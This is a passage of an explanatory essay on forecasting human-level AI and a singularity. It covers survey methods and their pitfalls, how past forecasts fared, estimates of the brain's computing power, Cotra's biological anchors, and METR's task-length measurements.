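AI Impacts asks each person for three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. It fits a smooth curve, the gamma distribution, to these points to estimate the chance that person would give for any other year. It then averages everybody's chances for each year. The date that newspapers report is the year in which this average reaches 50%, not the middle answer from a list of years.

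Averaging forecasts can produce an arrival year that no respondent believes in. If one respondent is certain that the machines will arrive during the 2030s and another is certain that they will arrive during the 2090s, the average probability that they will have arrived is 50% from 2040 to 2090. Any year in that period could serve as the combined forecast, although both respondents are sure that the machines won't arrive then.

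The real answers about occupations look somewhat like this. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, one large group gave chances near zero and another gave chances near certainty. The date of 2116 is just the year when the average of the two groups reaches 50%.

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data by combining the two questions and using the median chance for each year instead of the average. That moved the 50% date to 2073, twenty-six years later than the most quoted date, 2047. He also replaced the gamma curve, which can match two of a person's three points exactly but often not the third, and this made little difference. He has very low confidence that medians are better than averages here, so his result shows how much the date depends on choices that readers of the headline don't see, rather than correcting the 2047 date.

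He recommends giving a range instead, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. Even that range doesn't show how much respondents disagreed, since the middle half of them put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

### An expert panel and the public

AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore also surveys superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and compares their forecasts with those of AI experts and the public.

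Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the great majority of forecasts from the Institute's expert panel fell far short of AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. According to the panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. A reader who checked the full report objected that this summary was inaccurate.

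Pollsters seldom ask the public when a singularity might arrive. In October 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would become too advanced for people to control. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% thought it somewhat or very likely. Losing control of AI is part of what defines a singularity, but respondents could give the same answer whether they expected it in 2030 or 2300.

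Other evidence about the public's dates is mixed. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that non-experts in one earlier survey gave a median of 2039, much earlier than the experts did. But Portfolio reports that on the Institute's questions, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. The median member of the public thought that generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while the experts said 18%. Many people apparently think that AI will escape human control but will be of fairly little use at work for the next few years. These beliefs are compatible if people expect the danger to come later, but nobody seems to have asked them whether they do.

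### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2042 or 2047, but many of the same groups made short-term forecasts that can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. He found that the leaders of AI companies expected progress a little too soon, and that someone who read their "in six months" as "in six to eighteen months" would have done well.

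Todd joined the Institute's panel in August 2025 and scored his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecast. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

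The researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, they expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. In the December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Mathematicians have not finished checking the solution, but Todd says that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

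The date of 2054 also fits poorly with the same survey's date of 2042 for machines outperforming people at every task. Both dates could be right, since machines could do this without solving problems that no person has solved. But it is odd to expect that a machine better than every mathematician would need twelve more years to settle one famous question. The respondents probably never compared the two answers, because AI Impacts gives each person only some of the questions.

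Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. Because substantial help counts, this milestone is easier to reach than AI solving a problem on its own.

Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But his figures show that he made errors too, in the same direction as most other people. A more important limitation is that all these forecasts cover a single period in which AI progress sped up, so anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate. The forecasts also aren't independent tests, because better reasoning in AI models raises mathematics and programming scores together.

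How much the misses should change a forecaster's date for human-level AI depends on why she chose it. If she gave 2050 because she thought AI was improving slowly, and it has improved quickly, she should choose an earlier date. But if she expected AI to do well on tests while still lacking something necessary for long, unsupervised work, high test scores needn't change her date much. Todd also reports that most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment. A system that had overtaken people at all intellectual work would probably have such effects once firms had time to adopt it. The scoring is therefore good evidence that group forecasts have underestimated how quickly test results would improve, but weaker evidence about human-level AI, and weaker still about a singularity.

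### From human-level AI to a singularity

Most surveys are about when human-level AI will arrive, so using their answers to date a singularity requires an assumption about what happens next. AI Impacts has asked respondents about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will speed up technology, including AI itself, and could make progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave this argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct.

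Respondents also estimated what would happen after machines could do every task. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that the pace of technological progress would increase explosively within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. For AI vastly better than people at all professions, the medians were 10% and 60% over the same periods. Between 2016 and 2023, the expected date of human-level AI moved fourteen years earlier, but estimates of how soon these changes would follow it hardly changed.

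In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled a smaller group of 103 researchers who had published on AI and asked them directly about the later stages. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, states that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. About 26% thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, but only 6% thought superintelligence existed. Most of those who thought AI could already improve itself therefore did not think it had reached superintelligence.

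Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 70% of these researchers think superintelligence needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 52% think AGI does. Armstrong and Sotala argued that it is hard to predict when new ideas will arrive, but many of the respondents evidently expect this one soon or think it has already happened. Since 66% think AGI exists or will exist within five years, at least 18% must hold that view and also think AGI needs a breakthrough.

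In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the explosion would follow. He reserves "singularity" for a long burst of accelerating growth that leaves AI several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may reach roughly human level, and cites the surveys as a sign that many researchers expect this, but he objects that fast growth often stops. World population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

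His figures also show how much the date depends on the assumed growth rate, if intelligence can be measured on a single scale. If AI reached human level in 2042 and its intelligence then doubled every two years, it would be a thousand times as intelligent after twenty years, in 2062. In a model of Bostrom's that Thorstad describes, the same increase takes less than eighteen months, which gives 2043 or 2044. Two people who accept the latest AI Impacts date could therefore still disagree by almost two decades about when the singularity would arrive.

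### What respondents thought builders would need

A few survey questions about how human-level AI might be built bear on whether brain-like computing power would be enough. Müller and Bostrom asked which kinds of research would contribute most and let people choose several. Cognitive science came first, with 48%, while 42% chose algorithms discovered by studying the brain and 37% chose faster hardware. Among the AGI conference participants, 46% chose brain emulation, but none of the most-cited authors did.

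Ten years later, hardware looked more important. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how much less AI progress there would have been in the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been half as large. The researchers thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and less work by researchers or less progress in algorithms the least, but they gave all five inputs a substantial role. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have wiped out all progress.

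In an older poll, taken at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 49% of respondents expected people to understand the brain's basic operations within fifty years, well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Only 19% expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence in that time, so many respondents evidently did not think that understanding the brain was the last obstacle.

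Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a complete payment-processing website by 2028. But only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

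## Estimates of the brain's computing power

Every forecast based on the brain's computing power needs a value for N, the number of operations per second enough to do what a brain does. No instrument can measure N, so people estimate it indirectly, and their estimates range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³. The largest are for copying a brain molecule by molecule. Estimates for only doing what a brain does are much lower but still differ by a factor of about a billion.

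### Scaling up from one part of the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue in the eye, and one of the few neural circuits whose job researchers understand fairly well. About a million nerve fibres run from it to the brain, and each signals edges and movement in its own small patch of the image. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina processes about ten images a second, so matching it takes 10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

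In the same article, Moravec checked this figure against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second to do the work of Deep Blue's specialised chips, or a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Since the two players were nearly equal, the match is consistent with his figure if Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec found that plausible, but the match doesn't establish the fraction. If it were a three-thousandth, the same reasoning would put the brain's power at about 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

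Scaling up from the retina to the brain is also uncertain. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had once scaled by number of neurons instead of by size, and got 10¹³. He preferred size because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, replied that the two tissues are too different to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons. Carlsmith compared the retina and the brain by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use. By these measures, the brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, so Moravec's figure for the retina could imply 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain.

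The figure for the retina may itself be too low, because the retina does more than find edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to changes in light, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps between points. Two research groups have trained neural networks (programs made of simple connected units that learn from examples) to predict the signals real retinal cells send in response to natural images. Carlsmith estimates that these networks need 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s for each cell, while Moravec allowed a thousand. For the whole brain, that would mean 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But the networks were trained to reproduce each cell's signals closely, which may be far more than the rest of the brain needs to see. Carlsmith gives these higher figures little weight.

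Kurzweil scaled up from other brain regions. He used Lloyd Watts's work on how the auditory system locates sounds to estimate 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. His second estimate came from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation covered 10⁴ neurons and needed 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ for each neuron. Multiplying by the brain's 10¹¹ neurons gave 10¹⁵. According to Dettmers (2015), Kurzweil expected computers to reach brain-like power by 2020.

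An estimate of computing power per neuron that is right for the cerebellum could be much too low for the cortex. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and most of its neurons seem to have comparatively few synapses.

### Counting synapses

The most common method counts the signals between neurons, so it needs no working copy of any brain region. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels to the neuron's synapses, its junctions with other cells, and makes each receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The size of that effect is the synapse's weight. In the simplest model, a computer handles each spike at a synapse by adding the weight to a running total for the receiving neuron, which takes 1 FLOP. N is the number of synapses times the spikes arriving at each one per second times the FLOP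 needed per spike.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

These numbers are Carlsmith's. The first row comes from the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons, which have 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The second row is based mainly on the brain's energy use. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons fired 1.8 times a second on average, their spikes would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At 13 times a second, they would use more than the whole body does. Direct recordings often suggest faster firing, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

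Many older estimates, including the one behind Bostrom's upper figure of 10¹⁷, assumed about 100 spikes per neuron per second. With one spike a second and everything else unchanged, his calculation would give about 10¹⁵. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, this correction makes the forecast date about ten years earlier.

The third row is the least certain. Adding a weight takes 1 FLOP, but a real synapse's effect rises and fades over milliseconds, and the timing may matter. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers that and leaves room for other complications. Carlsmith expects 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would also be enough to model learning, in which the weights change.

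A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. This can matter even though there are at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, because the computer may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second or more. It has to update a synapse only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second. A simple model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich needs 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which follow the flow of charged particles through a neuron's membrane, need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks they are more detailed than the task requires.

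The brain also sends signals in other ways. Some chemicals diffuse past many cells at once, and glia, cells long thought only to support neurons, respond to and influence synapses. These signals matter to behaviour, but most are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes, and glia use far less energy than neurons. Carlsmith therefore doubts they would add much to the total.

A model that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at 1 FLOP per update. Some researchers build their simulations this way. The lower estimates therefore depend on skipping inactive synapses.

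Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He sees a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are personal judgements by a philosopher who consulted more than thirty experts, and he suspects that the people who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures. Many published estimates fall near his, but most come from multiplying the number of synapses by firing rate in much the same way, so a flaw in that method would make most of them wrong.

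### Emulation, energy and communication

Copying a particular brain may require much more detail than building a machine that can do the same work. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of biological detail. A model that tracks the average activity of groups of neurons would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. One that tracks individual spikes would need 10¹⁸, one that tracks the cell's chemistry 10²⁵, and one that tracks the random behaviour of single molecules 10⁴³.

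Carlsmith points out that the figure for spikes seems not to follow from the method used to reach it. The method appears to use 10¹⁵ components, each needing 10 FLOP per update and updated a thousand times a second, which comes to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. This tenfold discrepancy matters little compared with the choice of which level of detail to simulate. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, attendees favoured a level somewhere between spikes and cell chemistry, and the estimates for those two levels differ by seven orders of magnitude. The attendees had a special interest in emulation, so they may not represent neuroscientists in general.

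Physics sets a ceiling on the brain's computing power that can be calculated without knowing how the brain works. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Sandberg divided this by the minimum energy per bit and found that the brain could perform at most about 10²² erasures per second. A 1998 estimate put the energy that neurons actually use at 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum. If that applied to all the brain's processing, the ceiling would fall to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ erasures per second.

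This limits how many bits the brain can erase, which is not quite the same as limiting how many FLOPs a computer needs to imitate it. Some physical processes use very little energy but take an enormous amount of arithmetic to simulate. Carlsmith still thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the ceiling, partly because the other methods give lower figures.

AI Impacts started from communication instead, estimating that signals cross connections in the brain between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ times a second. The computers it examined performed about 600 FLOP for each signal. If brains had the same ratio, N would be between 10¹⁶ and a few times 10¹⁷. But that ratio comes from the way engineers build computers, and a brain could be doing much less arithmetic for each signal. At 1 FLOP per signal, the estimate would fall to about the low end of the synapse count. Carlsmith had not checked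 this method in detail and gave it little weight.

### The disagreement of 1992

In August 1992, Thinking Machines Corporation, an American maker of supercomputers, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge reports that the participants generally agreed that minds could exist in something other than living tissue, but experts were already far apart on the brain's raw computing power. A minority thought the largest computers of the time were within a factor of 1,000 of it.

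Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe. They cited research on whether a neuron processes information in its cytoskeleton, the scaffolding of fine protein fibres inside the cell. Vinge worked out that if they were right, the largest computers might fall short of the brain's computing power by as much as ten orders of magnitude.

Gaps of three and ten orders of magnitude differ by a factor of ten million, or just over 23 doublings, which would take about 35 years at eighteen months per doubling. Starting from 1992, computers would close the smaller gap in 2007 and the larger one in 2042. Vinge thought a singularity might never happen if the larger figure was right, but this follows only if hardware progress stops before computers close the gap.

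Projecting Bostrom's figure for the fastest supercomputer of 1997 back to 1992 at his rates of doubling gives roughly 10¹¹ operations per second. By this rough conversion, the first minority put the brain at no more than about 10¹⁴, and the second implied as much as 10²¹. In 2020 Carlsmith's central figure was 10¹⁵, and he still could not rule out 10²¹. After nearly thirty years of neuroscience, the range of serious estimates was about as wide as before. By 2020 forecasters could be more confident about hardware parity mainly because computers had become so much faster.

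### Where hardware has reached parity

Nvidia rates its H100, an AI chip released in 2022, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the 16-bit arithmetic that AI programs commonly use. In 2024, the American supercomputer El Capitan reached 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic.

| Estimate | Operations per second | One H100 | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse count, low end | 10¹³ | Passed | Passed |
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | Passed | Passed |
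| Carlsmith, central figure | 10¹⁵ | About level | Passed |
| Synapse count, high end | 10¹⁷ | Not reached | Passed |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spikes | 10¹⁸ | Not reached | Passed |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% likely to be too low | 10²¹ | Not reached | Not reached |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | Not reached | Not reached |

By most estimates of the computing power needed to do the brain's work, the largest computers are fast enough. This was already true in 2020, when Japan's Fugaku supercomputer passed the high end of the estimate based on counting synapses. Moravec's hardware forecast has been largely accurate. He expected cheap machines to match the brain's computing power in the 2020s, and by 2020 a processor costing about $10,000 could perform the 10¹⁴ operations per second that he thought this required.

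Whether any computer could reach 10²¹ FLOP/s depends on whether a data centre counts as one computer. A data centre with a million H100s, or fewer but faster chips, would reach that figure in theory. But its chips would have to exchange data over a network, so it might not be able to devote all its computing power to one mind. Such a data centre would still fall far short of the 10²⁵ FLOP/s estimate for cell chemistry, which would take ten billion H100s.

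The comparison slightly understates the power of supercomputers, because El Capitan's score is for 64-bit arithmetic, which takes more computation than 8-bit arithmetic. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be precise enough, and several studies suggest that a synapse's strength has only a small number of distinguishable levels.

### How much one neuron computes

The simplest synapse count assumes that a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. It treats dendrites, the branching extensions that receive the inputs, as plain wires. But two inputs that reach the same branch together may have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects, and dendrites can produce spikes of their own. In one experiment on living animals, they did so five to ten times as often as the cell body.

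In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how complicated a single neuron's computation is. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. They succeeded only with a large network of seven layers. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. So this receptor, rather than the model's overall detail, seemed to make the neuron hard to predict.

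Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. Simulating 10¹¹ neurons would therefore take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is close to the gap that the second minority at the 1992 workshop had in mind. In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Dettmers had estimated about 10²¹ FLOP/s, based on the computation done by dendrites and other parts of the cell.

Beniaguev and colleagues called their network an upper bound and thought that a smaller one would probably be enough. Their network also had to predict both the timing of spikes and the neuron's voltage very precisely, though the brain may not depend on such precision. A more basic objection is that something can be hard to predict without being able to compute much, as with a hurricane, which forecasters need a supercomputer to predict.

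Beniaguev and colleagues proposed settling this by teaching a single living neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons compute far more than estimates based on synapse counts allow for. Paul Christiano, who advised on Carlsmith's report, was very sceptical that the experiment would work.

Other researchers have needed much less computation. In 2018 a group led by Balázs Ujfalussy fed inputs resembling those in a living brain into a detailed model of a different cortical neuron. They predicted its voltage with over 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying one further mathematical step to the total. This may have been enough because realistic inputs are easier to handle than random ones, or because the two kinds of neuron differ. Both groups were predicting computer models of neurons. To check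 how good those models are, researchers would need to record everything that reaches a living neuron's dendrites, which they cannot yet do.

Dendrites branch like a tree, which also suggests that they add only a limited amount of computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP, and deciding whether to fire might take another 10, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each of which does its own 10-FLOP calculation before passing on a result, the total rises only to 1,120. A tree can't have more of these branch calculations than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

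This argument, which Carlsmith credits to Dario Amodei, assumes that the computer already handles every input at every moment. But the synapse count's totals are low because they include the work for an input only when a spike arrives. If the branches still needed updating every millisecond, a hundred or a thousand of them per neuron could raise the total by a similar factor, from the central figure of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸. That is still within El Capitan's capacity, and only something like the seven-layer network would raise the estimate beyond it.

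Counting parts can also overestimate computing power. Carlsmith imagines someone applying the method to the V100, the $10,000 processor of 2020, without knowing how it works. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Allowing 1 FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip performs only about 10¹⁴. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because many transistors must work together to do one useful operation.

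Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent one quantity. One study suggested that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A computer with reliable parts might store those variables directly and do without most of the neurons. Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower figure more persuasive than those for a higher one, but he had not investigated the possibility of leaving out neurons in this way in depth.

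### Memory, and what the number means

A computer also has to store and fetch the synapses. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses would fill 100 terabytes and 10¹⁵ would fill 1,000. Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the weights for his simulation on the scale of a human brain. He did not have that much memory, so the computer recalculated the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. The brain stores and processes information in the same place, whereas an ordinary computer has to move data between its memory and processor.

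Carlsmith accepts the objection, and his figures cover only arithmetic. The H100 roughly matches his central estimate for arithmetic, but its 80 gigabytes of memory could hold less than a thousandth of 10¹⁴ one-byte weights. Engineers can spread the weights over many chips, but the speed at which the chips exchange data may then become the limit.

The last objection is that a brain does not have a number of FLOP/s, because it does not work by adding and multiplying numbers in scientific notation. Carlsmith compares the question to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, which has no answer until someone says what the bricks are for. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that carries the same traffic. If the new bridge must also resemble the old one, the number depends on how close the resemblance has to be. For brains, Sandberg and Bostrom's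 estimates range from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, depending on how closely the copy must resemble the original.

Carlsmith avoids this problem by asking only how much computing power would be enough to match the brain. The answer is hard to use in a forecast because a smaller amount might also be enough. Human-level AI might therefore be possible before computers reach N. If it still doesn't exist after they reach N, a lack of computing power can't be the reason.

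## Forecasts calculated from computing power and AI progress

A value for N gives a date for a machine that could run a mind, but someone still has to produce the software, which developers now do by training. In her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used training compute to try to forecast when a company could afford to train "transformative AI". She defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which would not necessarily bring about a singularity.

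### Cotra's biological anchors

Nobody knows how much training compute transformative AI would take, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors. The simplest is the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up and learn a profession, which takes about thirty years, or 10⁹ seconds. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, the total is 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra expected machines to learn less efficiently than people, so she centred her estimate for this anchor well above 10²⁴ FLOP.

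The largest anchor is the computation performed over the course of evolution, which shaped much of the brain before any child began to learn. Cotra estimated that all the animals alive at a typical moment in the past billion years together performed about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP, seventeen orders of magnitude more than one person's brain performs from birth to adulthood.

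She gave most of the weight to anchors in between. These assume a neural network that needs about as much computing power to run as a brain, and estimate how many training examples it needs from the measured relation between network size and number of examples. The result then depends heavily on how long each example is. A prediction of the next word in a text can be checked immediately, but when a network is learning to run a company, it might take months to see whether a decision was good.

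| Anchor | What training is assumed to take | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs while growing up, adjusted upwards | 5% |
| Network, short examples | A brain-sized network with feedback in seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Network, medium examples | The same, with feedback in hours or days | 30% |
| Network, long examples | The same, with feedback in weeks or years | 15% |
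| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains in history | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

To turn the anchors into dates, she projected three trends. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP. Together, these trends make the largest affordable training run grow tenfold about every two and a half years while budgets are growing, and about every four years afterwards.

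The weighted result was an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030, mainly for two reasons. She had come to think that AI able to speed up AI research, especially by writing code, could soon lead to the other capabilities of transformative AI, and that developers might be able to train such AI on short examples.

Companies have since passed the simplest anchor. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the computation a brain does in thirty years of growing up. If the training took three months, the computers must have worked at the combined rate of well over two thousand brains. For xAI's Grok 3, released in 2025, Epoch AI estimates between 4 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

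Anyone who had expected 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough should have expected transformative AI by 2023, so that version of the lifetime anchor has failed. This does little to weaken Cotra's own forecast, because she gave that anchor only 5% of the weight and had adjusted it upwards. With a more efficient way of learning, 10²⁴ FLOP may still be enough. Children learn with that much, if Carlsmith's figure is right, and they read far less text than GPT-4 was trained on, but engineers in 2023 had no method as efficient as a child's.

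### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that figures about the brain do not constrain when AGI will arrive. He pointed out that nobody would forecast AGI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. A brain and a computer use electricity so differently that the comparison is useless, and he thought the same was true of computation. Each new idea in machine learning changes how much compute a given result takes, and nobody can predict those ideas by counting synapses. He also noticed that Cotra's median was thirty years after her report. He called the tendency to forecast AGI thirty years away Platt's law, after the Charles Platt who had complained to Vinge.

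In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, agreed that the anchors could not pinpoint a year and valued them mainly for setting loose bounds. If training can partly replace knowledge of how to design a mind, then a large enough training run should eventually succeed even if researchers have few new ideas. The anchors give a rough idea of how large that run might have to be, and so of how late AI could plausibly arrive, since better ideas would only bring the date forward.

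Karnofsky's reply is valid, but the bound it leaves is very loose. A training run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would be more than a hundred trillion times as large as Grok 3's. The comparison with watts is unfair in one respect, because giving a computer more electricity doesn't by itself make its programs more capable, while giving neural networks more training compute has done so for over a decade. But Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's median depended on her assumptions about what AI would need to do and how it could learn. It moved by ten years in two years because she changed those assumptions.

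### Measuring the length of tasks

Forecasters can also measure what AI systems do and extend the trend, without comparing them to the brain. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this is difficult because AI systems soon get nearly full marks on any one test, and scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. In March 2025, METR got around this problem by combining three sets of tasks, mostly in software, and rating each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. The easiest tasks take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest take eight hours or more.

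METR fits a curve to each AI model's results. The model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where b sets how steeply the curve falls. The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, which was released in November 2025.

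A model often fails at tasks shorter than its horizon, which doesn't measure how long the model can work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also reads an 80% horizon off the same curve, which was only 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. Together, the 50% and 80% horizons imply that b is about 0.6, which makes the curve very shallow. Doubling a task's length from about five hours to ten lowers the predicted chance of success only from 50% to about 40%.

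The shallowness of that curve is one reason to distrust the longest horizon estimates. Even after METR expanded its collection in January 2026, only 31 tasks took a person eight hours or more, up from 14. If a model succeeds at three more of these by luck, its success rate on long tasks rises by ten percentage points, which roughly doubles the estimated horizon on a curve like Opus 4.5's. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, its horizon is longer than anything METR has measured, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

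An error of this kind affects the apparent pace more than it affects any one date. If horizons have really grown fivefold in a year but the latest reading is double the true value, the growth will look tenfold. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. By early 2026 *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at ten times a year, a doubling about every three and a half months. That essay also expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, and they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their computing budget. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, from February 2026, METR's Joel Becker says he believes progress is accelerating, but the story adds that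 it could just as easily be slowing down.

The trend is also hard to extend to human-level AI because METR's tasks have clear instructions and a clear test of success, and much human work has neither. Second Thoughts concluded in 2025 that we could learn little about AGI from the study, except that it was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. A forecaster who wants a date from the trend has to decide what horizon would be long enough, which can't be determined from METR's data.

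### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development in 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted to write a scenario that played out from start to finish because they thought no good one existed.

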